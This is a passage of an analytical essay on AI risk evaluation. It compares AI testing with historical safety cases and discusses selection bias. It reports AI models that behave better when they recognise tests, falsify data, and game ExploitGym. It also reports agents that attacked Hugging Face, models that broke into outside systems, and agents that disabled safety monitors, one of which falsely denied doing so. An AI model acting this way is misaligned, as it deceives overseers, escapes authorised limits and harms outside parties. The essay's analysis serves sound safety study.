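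Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts and find that several of the older problems recur in AI. Most current models of AI risk treat the steps of an attack as independent, which is the same mistake as assuming that a flood will disable only one pump. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps and the system has an even chance of completing each one. It succeeds one time in 32 if the steps are independent, but one time in two if a single underlying skill decides all five.

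Jackson and colleagues also worry that the scenarios analysts choose cover only part of the danger, so their totals may be lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government decide which safeguard to buy first, but it cannot show that an AI model is safe enough to release. Most of the risk models describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while attackers and defenders adapt from month to month. Analysts could update their work more often, but workshop participants doubted that this small field could keep up.

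The hardest problem is checking the risk models' estimates. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that the AI risk models describe have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues find that near misses are poorly documented. An AI project could improve the records of near misses. If it recorded every escape from a test environment and every unauthorised action, using the same definitions for each new AI model, it would have a rate for small failures within months. Analysts could then test at least the lower branches of their trees against that rate. The project would need to stop staff from narrowing the definitions, because Feynman found NASA staff arguing that a cracked turbine blade was not a failure as long as it had not broken off.

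Another approach is to look for unsafe conditions without estimating how often they cause accidents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses three methods from safety engineering, including one that Leveson developed. Analysts using her method map who or what is supposed to control each part of a system, then work out how each instruction could be unsafe if it came too late, at the wrong time or never. They use another method to look for danger that builds up from ordinary variations in people's work when no single control has failed, which is close to what Vaughan saw at NASA. Neither method would give a minister an accident rate to compare with a threshold, but they could show that an agent's access to the internet depended on a reviewer who had no time to read its logs. A project could correct that without knowing how often it would lead to an accident.

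## Testing a system that may recognise the test

An inspector can learn how a safety valve will behave in an emergency by opening and closing it a thousand times at the right pressure, because the valve behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. Every method of counting failures relies on this consistency. An AI model, however, may be able to tell a test from ordinary use. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, its test record will make it look safer than it is.

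### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose a lab runs 3,000 independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the tests resemble real use, the 3/N rule gives 95 per cent confidence that the model fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 12 trillion chance of passing them all.

Now suppose that the model fails 1 per cent of the time in use, but recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. It can fail only in the tests it does not recognise:

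- Chance of failing any one test: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- Chance of passing one test: 0.9999
- Chance of passing all 3,000: 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = about 74 per cent

This model fails ten times as often as the bound allows, and it would still usually pass. More generally, if r is the share of tests a model recognises and p is its failure rate in use, its chance of passing N tests is

(1 − (1 − r) × p)ᴺ

Only N × (1 − r) of the tests provide any information about use, so the bound rises from 3/N to 3/(N × (1 − r)). For 3,000 clean tests:

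| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Bound on the failure rate in use | Chance that a model failing 1% of the time passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 12 trillion |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% | 1 in 3 million |
| 90% | 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 3 | No useful bound | 97% |

If a model recognises half of its tests, the bound only doubles, so a report that a model recognised 40 per cent of its tests need not be alarming. The evidence becomes weak when the share is close to 100 per cent or unknown.

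The table also assumes that recognition is random, which it probably isn't. Testers can easily imitate a routine request, but a convincing emergency is harder to stage. A model might therefore recognise only half of its tests but nearly all of those for the worst behaviour. More tests of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise them by the same signs.

A clean record may also do little to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. A safe model that fails once in 100,000 uses has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 tests, while the dangerous model that recognises nearly all of the tests has a 74 per cent chance. A regulator who first thought the two equally likely should, after a clean record, be only 57 per cent confident that the model is the safe one. The Shuttle's first 24 flights were also weak evidence, but only because there were so few.

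### How often models notice

In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use. Figures for particular models come mostly from system cards, documents in which developers describe a model's tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an outside testing group unrelated to the space programme. In 41.1 per cent of samples at high reasoning effort, and 50.6 per cent at maximum, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. An older model, GPT-5.5, did so in 27.7 per cent at high effort. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 36 of 100. Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, said that the low rates of misbehaviour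 were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Recognition alone could explain all of that drop only if Astra had recognised as tests more than 99 per cent of the runs that its predecessor treated as real. The rates of stated recognition are far lower, so some of the improvement may well be real. But this inference assumes that the model writes down when it recognises a test.

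Anthropic has examined activity inside a model's network for signs that it recognises a test without writing this down. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, gives the results from April 2026. Researchers found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. When they classified individual turns of conversation, 6.5 per cent had only the internal signs, 0.8 per cent had only a mention of a test in the written reasoning, and in 0.3 per cent both were present. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous.

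A tester who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of recognition. The internal method was also unreliable, giving a clear signal in only about a quarter of the turns where the model openly mentioned a test. Anthropic still thought it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. By June it was describing recognition in a later model, Mythos 5, as "significant, and not always verbalized", and it reported that another new model, Sonnet 5, mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models.

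Testers can also try to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to models and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. Astra mentioned a possible test in 9.6 per cent of these reruns, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work. Some of that gap probably comes from Astra itself, since several other models had produced the original work. When OpenAI asked another model to pick out the real version of each task, that model chose the simulation 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

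The simulation produced 34 serious warnings for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer warnings than Sol. Those tasks therefore do not explain the improvement, though it might still be explained by a model recognising a test without saying so. This is better evidence than a set of invented emergencies, but it covers ordinary coding, where opportunities for catastrophe are rare.

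### Whether noticing changes what they do

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. OpenAI therefore measures two things separately. "Verbalized metagaming" means that a model's written reasoning discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. "Oversight gaming" is the narrower case in which the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. OpenAI uses another model to classify the reasoning and acknowledges that this does not establish cause and effect.

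To establish that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to vary that recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. The blog post *When AIs Scheme* summarises an experiment in which a model schemed more when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less when they inserted such reasoning. This is fairly direct evidence that recognition can improve behaviour, though edited reasoning is artificial and newer models may respond differently.

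Behaving differently in a test also does not prove that a model intends to deceive. It may have learned in training to be cautious on certain kinds of task, and the test may resemble one of them. OpenAI has found reasoning in which a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment", and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. It is hard to tell whether such a model is trying to fool its testers or just trying to get a high score.

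Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting where someone seemed to have left the internet connected by mistake. According to OpenAI's card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. The institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test overstates the danger.

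OpenAI reported that in a different test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases. Astra's rates in two tests of fairly similar conduct were therefore zero and 12 per cent. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often Astra would do this in real work.

### Tests that reached real companies

The Hugging Face break-in happened during what the agents knew was a test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents had set up an unauthorised message board, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there.

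Most of the agents involved had already obtained the answer to their task by cheating. Some had also read the public paper and code for ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would check how they had found the answer. Many therefore kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a solution that would pass. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra attacks did not raise their scores. OpenAI also blames training that had rewarded complex cheating, the agents' persistence on apparently impossible tasks, and their readiness to adopt one another's goals.

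In this case, reasoning about the test made the agents' behaviour worse. They were trying to cheat, but they seem to have wanted to pass the test rather than to appear safe. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but OpenAI, which was running the test, did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July.

Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake, treating the real internet as part of a test. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password or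 key leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The earliest incident was in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

Anthropic had first described three of the incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had considered them closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it thought it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they wrote.

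Two experiments had changed its view of Mythos 5. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1 per cent during the incident. In the second, the researchers replayed part of the transcript with stronger evidence that the setting was real. At one point, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, but it went on acting outside the exercise about as often. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the target was live on the public internet.

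Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but it found no attempt to conceal what they had done and no goals beyond their assigned tasks. That finding concerns their actions, and it is less clear whether the reasons they gave were sincere. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic calls that effect modest, but some of the model's answers also contradicted one another, so they cannot all have been honest reports of its beliefs.

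Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation, but it has since built one. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. This suggests that the newer models are better, but the rates are hard to interpret because the situation was fake and, in every harmful run, the model treated it as fake in some way.

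These incidents reveal a danger that the calculation with 3,000 tests leaves out. A model that behaves badly only when it classifies a task as a test will do real damage if it sometimes misclassifies real work, and its developers may have dismissed the same behaviour in tests as an artefact. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low, citing the uncertainty these disclosures created.

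### A false denial

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases from its everyday coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) names the models. On 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, OpenAI found that an agent running Astra had removed a safety monitor from a program it was moving, then told the programmer it had not.

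The denial was false, but that alone does not make it a lie, since a person who gives a wrong answer may have forgotten or misunderstood the question. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. This makes it less likely that the Astra agent failed to notice the removal. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times reports that the company had not ruled out a tendency to evade monitoring.

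To show that the agent intended to deceive the programmer, investigators would need evidence that it still represented the removal when it answered, and that it gave its answer in order to make the programmer believe something false. They could replay the conversation with small changes, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and see whether the denial disappeared when the agent had nothing to gain from it. Even then, a single case would not show how often such deception occurs.

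In tests designed to provoke models into misrepresenting their coding work, OpenAI had found that at maximum reasoning effort Astra did so a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests therefore gave reason to expect some dishonesty from Astra, and in October it made a false statement about a safeguard to a person who might have relied on it.

### What Chernobyl's operators did not know

The nearest precedent in the older programmes is concealment by people. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design whose control rods slowed the reaction by absorbing neutrons. A length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does, hung below each rod. When an operator lowered a rod from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which could speed up the reaction there for a few seconds. This was dangerous mainly when nearly all the rods started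 from the top.

Physicists starting up an RBMK reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania in 1983 found that inserting the control rods could initially increase reactivity. The chief designer told the other plants that he would change the design, but nobody made the changes before the Chernobyl accident, and the operating instructions did not explain the danger. The international expert group that revised its account of the accident in 1992 found that many people had apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The operators had a rule about keeping a minimum number of rods in the core, but they did not know that a safe shutdown depended on it.

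On 26 April 1986 the operators at Chernobyl had withdrawn almost all the control rods when they pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged within seconds, and the shutdown system helped to destroy the reactor. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet officials put most of the blame on the operators.

It is unclear how much of this was intentional. Soviet secrecy kept plants from learning about one another's accidents, and structural secrecy may explain some of the rest. Designers who thought the flaw would never matter also had little reason to insist on a warning. Whatever the reason, the operators did not know about the flaw, so an investigator could conclude that they should have been warned without settling the designers' motives.

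A physical system can also have a misleading test record, since routine shutdowns with enough rods in the core would not have revealed the flaw. But the measurements at Ignalina were sound, and any physicist who repeated them under the same conditions would have found the same effect. The only concealment was in how people handled the results. Once the facts were disclosed, engineers could modify the rods in the remaining reactors and check that the changes worked.

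### When the hazard itself may mislead

An AI project would have the same human problem. Anthropic says it trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

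People here gave an obvious benefit more weight than an uncertain warning, as happened on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, although nobody hid anything. If a model can recognise tests, such warnings could be even weaker. Suppose that one version misbehaves in 10 per cent of uses and another in 5 per cent, and that both recognise 90 per cent of tests and behave well in those. Their failure rates in testing will be 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a difference that testers could easily miss amid random variation. Barkett and colleagues warn that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, and tests that a model recognises would make this easier by hiding the deviation.

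People also recognise tests and try to look better in them. In 2014 the US Navy found that sailors at a nuclear training site in South Carolina, part of the programme Rickover once led, had been sharing exam answers for at least seven years. It decided to expel at least 34 of them. The cheating did not cause a reactor accident, probably in part because the Navy also watched its trainees at work and its reactors could tolerate mistakes.

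Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring exhaust on the road, and American regulators announced the violation in 2015. Once someone suspected that the laboratory results were misleading, they could check them by measuring emissions from cars in use.

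AI developers can do this for failures that are frequent and limited. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model designed for long tasks and saw failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A state project could likewise give a model more work and wider access in stages. But a model that was intentionally misleading its developers might behave well until it had enough access to do serious harm.

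Examining a model's internals might eventually reveal such an intention, because it does not rely on what the model says about itself. Anthropic has also experimented with suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test. If the model then behaves worse, recognition was probably making it look better. Internal and written evidence rarely agreed for Mythos Preview, which suggests that these methods are still too imprecise to certify a model as safe.

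Independent investigators would need more access to an AI project than to a reactor, where they could repeat a measurement on similar equipment. Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* calls for independent review whenever a model has helped to build its own tests, by a separate team that uses a different model or no AI. This precaution makes sense because a model, unlike a valve, could in principle corrupt the instruments that measure it.

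Some safeguards do not depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Engineers can check that a cable is disconnected much as they check a valve, and the result is the same whether or not the model detects the inspection.

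## How the choice of historical cases shapes the lesson

People who use history to forecast the safety of an AI project tend to choose cases that are well known for how they ended, such as the loss of *Challenger*, which killed seven people, or Apollo, which reached the Moon. In the disasters they will find warnings that managers brushed aside, and in the successes they will find engineers who spoke up and managers who listened. They can get every fact right and still badly misjudge how often ignoring warnings leads to disaster, or how often heeding them leads to success.

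### Starting from the disasters

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they ended in disaster or success, which hides how often the same conditions preceded a different outcome. Suppose a country has run 100 large technical projects, and staff drifted away from their own safety rules in 80 of them. Ten projects ended in disaster, including nine where staff had drifted. A study of only those ten would miss the 71 projects where staff drifted and no disaster followed.

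Suppose that 80 of 100 projects drift, and that 9 of those 80 fail, along with 1 of the other 20. Drift then roughly doubles the risk of failure, from 5 per cent to 11. An investigator who reads only the ten accident reports will find drift in 90 per cent of them, and may well conclude, wrongly, that drift usually ends badly. A forecaster who learns that a new project has drifted should raise the estimated chance of disaster only from 10 per cent, the rate for all 100 projects, to 11.

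The accident reports could not even establish that drift was dangerous. For that, the investigator would need to know how many of the 90 safe projects had drifted too:

| Projects that drifted, out of 100 | Drifting projects that failed | Other projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 of 30 (30%) | 1 of 70 (1.4%) |
| 80 | 9 of 80 (11%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| 90 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 95 | 9 of 95 (9%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

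The ten reports would be the same in every row, even though drift multiplies the risk by about twenty in the top row and halves it in the bottom row.

Thiokol's engineers made this mistake on the night before *Challenger*'s launch, when their charts left out the flights without O-ring damage.

The political scientist Barbara Geddes found the same error in well-known research on economic growth. Many scholars thought that suppressing trade unions helped poor countries grow, because Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all restrained labour while growing fast. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries from 1 (free unions) to 4 (severe repression). Repression explained only 7 per cent of the variation in their growth between 1960 and 1982, and if anything, the more repressive countries grew slightly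 more slowly.

Researchers can choose cases by their outcome without meaning to. Among East Asian countries alone, repression seemed to explain 56 per cent of the variation in growth. But these countries' economies had grown by an average of 5.2 per cent a year, compared with 1 per cent in Africa, so choosing countries by region was almost the same as choosing them by growth.

Barkett and colleagues chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because a study of normalization needs detailed documents that "intact organizations withhold". But investigators could collect those documents only because something had gone badly wrong, so choosing cases by their records was almost the same as choosing them by disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies, but it is weaker support than it seems. It covered how researchers had applied the idea of normalized deviance, so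 it would have been surprising if the reviewers had found an industry without normalized deviance.

None of this refutes Barkett and colleagues, who claim to show how drift works and give no failure rate. Geddes thinks such studies are ideal for working out how something happens and for suggesting causes, although they cannot test the theories they suggest. Vaughan followed the decision to launch *Challenger* from document to document, and a single case traced that closely is good evidence that conscientious people can approve a fatal launch. That case doesn't show how many other agencies tolerated something similar without a disaster.

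A study's end date can also bias it. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that countries eventually learn to control inflation. His study of Chile ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33 per cent to 5 per cent one year and 10 per cent the next, but those two years were exceptional. Similarly, a history of the Shuttle that stopped in December 1985 would have covered 23 flights without a death. Anyone who judges the AI labs now has to stop in December 2026, because there is no later evidence.

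### Starting from the triumphs

Survivorship bias, the error of drawing lessons only from cases that lasted or succeeded, can make a risky method look better than it is. Suppose that 100 projects use a cautious method and each score 50 points. Another 100 take a big risk, and half of them score 90 while the other half collapse and score 10. Both methods average 50. But people soon forget the projects that collapsed, so the risky method appears to average 90 and the cautious one 50.

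Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, adds that people call the same decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, although the result often depends heavily on chance (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004).

In the race to the Moon, both sides flew their Moon rockets with every stage live from the first launch. That choice looks bold for the Saturn V because the rocket worked, but reckless for the Soviet N1, which never did. A reader who knew only about Apollo might conclude that boldness works and never learn about the ground tests that justified it, because a successful flight gives no reason to look for them.

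*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* draws its lesson from Apollo and deals with the Soviet programme in a few sentences, stating that the Soviets prioritised speed, cut corners and never reached the Moon. The Soviets also had far less money, feuding design bureaus and a chief designer, Sergei Korolev, who died in 1966. One success and one failure that differed in so many ways can't show how much of the result was due to safety practice.

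### The cases nobody counts

Cancelled programmes are easy to overlook. CERN's collider is the usual example of a huge machine that physicists ran responsibly, but the United States had begun a larger one, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after about $2 billion had been spent and some 23 kilometres of tunnel dug. It never ran, so it has no accident record, but its files might show how managers handled bad news while their funding was in danger. An AI project could easily face the same threat to its funding.

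Some cancellations may be successes for safety. The United States worked on nuclear-powered aircraft for about fifteen years until President Kennedy ended the programme in 1961, and the danger of a crash was one of the objections. When a government abandons a hazardous idea before it causes a disaster, historians have no accident or achievement to write about, so they have less reason to study what the government did right.

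Secrecy keeps other cases out of the public record. Anyone who counted nuclear accidents from that record in 1970 would have missed one of the worst. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, near Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling failed. The authorities eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described the disaster in 1976, and the Soviet government acknowledged it only in 1989.

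Near misses are the cases most easily lost from the historical record. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its pilot misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic controllers. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, another airline had warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told anyone else. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of near misses from across the industry.

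These gaps bias the record in different directions. Hidden accidents make old programmes look safer than they were. Forgotten cancellations may make them look more successful, but can also hide sensible decisions to stop. An unrecorded near miss hides both a danger and whatever prevented the accident.

Writers on AI also draw on the same few historical episodes. Hatz found her 43 works through a keyword search of academic databases and the web, with written rules about what to include. This method is sound, but it could not widen the range of history the works cover. Three of the works study the same seven years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945, so any conclusion they share should not be treated as a finding from three separate programmes.

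### When nobody would be left to count

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, apply the idea to the Earth. Life has survived here for nearly four billion years, but that does not by itself show that natural events which could destroy a planet are very rare. Even if such events were common, any surviving observers would find themselves on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom say that our survival alone does not even rule out that a typical region of space loses all its life every 10,000 years.

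Earth's survival is weak evidence that such disasters are rare, because we could not have lived to observe its destruction. Better evidence comes from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the other planets in the solar system has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see stars more than 10 billion years old. This evidence does not cover vacuum decay, in which space itself would collapse into a different physical state and the collapse would spread at the speed of light. Nobody could watch it destroy another planet, because the destruction would arrive at the same moment as the light.

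For vacuum decay they use the Earth's age instead. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late for a habitable planet. If regions of space decay at random, once every τ years on average, then few late planets ever get the chance to form. The share of observers who live on planets that formed at time t is proportional to

f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

where f(t) is the rate at which habitable planets would form if there were no catastrophes. With frequent decay, nearly all observers would find that their planet had formed early. Ours formed late, so Tegmark and Bostrom conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. Natural collisions of the relevant kind should trigger disaster at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, on their reading of the Brookhaven report, so they put the risk from colliders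 below one in a trillion a year.

Kent found a mistake in the first version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that an asteroid can destroy a planet only after it has formed. Early and late planets then face the same risk per year, so the formation date can't be used to estimate that risk. The argument works only for a catastrophe that could also have stopped the planet from forming. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which meets this condition. Kent also objected that on the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 falls to 10, which would make the bound for colliders 100 times weaker.

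Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people might survive. Suppose that a giant volcanic eruption has a 1 in 2 chance of happening in each million years, and that humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving one. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in a given period of their past is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1 in 11

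The true chance is 5.5 times that, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the danger. For a disaster that nobody could survive, they think the record deserves no confidence.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this correction is a mistake. The factor of 5.5 shows how few eruptions survivors would see given a known chance of eruption, but real survivors know how many eruptions they have seen and have to estimate the chance. Their survival is also evidence that deadly eruptions are rare, since few species would last long otherwise.

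Suppose that survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They can compare a true chance of 1 in 2 per period with a true chance of 1 in 11:

- **Surviving all 11 periods.** The probability is about 1 in 720 if the chance is 1 in 2, and 39 per cent if it is 1 in 11. This favours the lower chance by about 280 to 1.
- **Finding exactly one eruption, given survival.** The probability is 39 per cent if the chance is 1 in 2, and 10 per cent if it is 1 in 11. This favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1.
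- **Both together.** The evidence favours the lower chance by about 70 to 1.

The simple estimate of one eruption in 11 periods was therefore reasonable. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's past but whose existence never depended on it. She would have the same geological evidence as we do, and it is hard to see why she should draw a different conclusion. This seems right to me as a matter of ordinary evidence, but Thomas acknowledges that it depends on the disputed question of how to reason about chance events that also change the number of observers.

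The dispute hardly affects the records of reactors and rockets. Historians would have survived to record every accident those programmes had, and almost every one they could have had. The effect matters for the few dangers that could have killed everyone, such as a nuclear test igniting the atmosphere or a collider producing a strangelet that kept growing.

The human past is also no help in estimating the risk from advanced AI, because there was no advanced AI in it. This problem is much simpler than observation selection. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds do not cover disasters that become possible only with new technology. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, infer from 200,000 years of human survival that the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, but this bound does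 not cover technological risks either.

### American and Soviet naval reactors

A fairer test of safety culture would compare programmes that had similar technology but different results. The American and Soviet navies come fairly close. Both began building submarine reactors in the same decade, in secret and for the same arms race, and both relied mainly on pressurised-water reactors.

The American reactors have had no accident known to have harmed anyone. Soviet submarines had at least ten accidents in which a reactor lost its coolant or ran out of control. In July 1961, K-19's cooling system leaked in the North Atlantic, which could have melted the core. Sailors went into the reactor compartment to rig up another water supply, and eight of them died within weeks. The National Interest's *Chernobyl At Sea* describes the refuelling of K-431, which had two water-cooled reactors, at Chazhma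 Bay on the Pacific coast in August 1985. Workers lifted a reactor's lid too far, which started a chain reaction, and the explosion killed ten people.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If both fleets had run their reactors for the same length of time and equally safely, and the Soviet rate were typical, the Americans should also have expected ten accidents. Their chance of having none would have been about 1 in 22,000. But this calculation uses a broader definition of an accident for the Soviet fleet than for the American one. *Accidents involving nuclear submarines*, a list in the Australian activist newspaper *Green Left*, includes primary coolant leaks from USS *Guardfish* in 1973 and USS *Hawkbill* in 1979, and analysts might count a similar leak as an accident if it happened on a Soviet submarine.

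A count of fatal accidents depends less on how an accident is defined. At least three of the Soviet accidents killed people. If the expected number of fatal accidents for the Americans was also three, they had about a 5 per cent chance of having none. The difference is still probably real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the count of ten suggests.

The contrast shows that physics, secrecy and an arms race did not determine how safe a reactor programme would be. The circumstances of the Soviet accidents also suggest that how people worked mattered. Six of the ten happened while a submarine was being built, refuelled or repaired, or was otherwise out of service. Careful procedures can do much to prevent accidents in a shipyard, where nobody is under fire and work can usually wait until the next day.

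It is much less certain that culture was the main cause. The Soviet Union was poorer, its shipyards had quality problems, and it was trying to catch up. Its reactors were also more varied. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Nordic nuclear safety research body NKS, covers reactors cooled by liquid metal as well as water. The US Navy tried liquid metal and gave it up early, perhaps because of Rickover's caution. However, most of the ten accidents involved water-cooled reactors, so the choice of coolant does not fully explain them.

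The comparison also depends on what each government has disclosed. The environmental group Bellona (2003) reported that when it asked the Russian navy about accidents on Soviet nuclear submarines, the navy's commander, Vladimir Kuroyedov, admitted only the one on K-19. Bellona calls that accident the first on a Soviet nuclear submarine, but NKS lists one on K-8 the year before and warns that some of its own assessments may be wrong. The IAEA had to revise its 1991 inventory of radioactive waste at sea after Russia supplied information about Soviet dumping. A researcher who compared the Soviet and American navies in 1985 would have found a much smaller difference, and the American record still comes largely from the US Navy itself.

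A comparison within one country removes some of these problems. The US Army also ran small reactors. On 3 January 1961 a crew member at one of them, SL-1 in Idaho, pulled the central control rod too far out by hand, causing a power surge that killed all three men on duty. The Army and the Navy had the same government, industry and atomic energy authority, so national wealth and Soviet secrecy cannot explain their different results. The reactor's design could explain them, since moving a single rod was enough to cause the surge. But the programme's own engineers accepted that design, and their standards are part of what a study of safety culture should examine.

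### Better ways to choose

The most important remedy is to decide which cases belong in a study before looking at how they ended. Geddes recommends identifying every case to which a theory should apply and, if there are too many, choosing among them at random. A researcher studying deadlines would list every programme that had one, including little-known ones.

Geddes also shows how choosing cases by the supposed cause can change the result. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued from France, Russia and China that foreign military threats help to bring about revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social conditions that Skocpol thought necessary, and found eight cases in which a country had lost a war and been invaded or lost territory. Only one led to a revolution within twenty years, in Bolivia in 1952. Geddes does not consider this a disproof, because her cases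 were not a random sample and her measure of threat was crude. But studying only the three revolutions could not have shown how often defeat led to no revolution.

When there are too few cases for statistics, researchers can compare pairs that are alike in most respects. Four pairs could be useful for an AI project:

| Pair | What they had in common | What differed besides safety culture |
|---|---|---|
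| American and Soviet naval reactors | Arms race, secrecy, mostly water-cooled reactors | Wealth, industrial quality, disclosure |
| US Navy and US Army reactors | Country, period, atomic energy authority | Purpose, size of programme |
| Saturn V and N1 | Race to the Moon, all stages live on the first flight | Money, feuding Soviet design bureaus |
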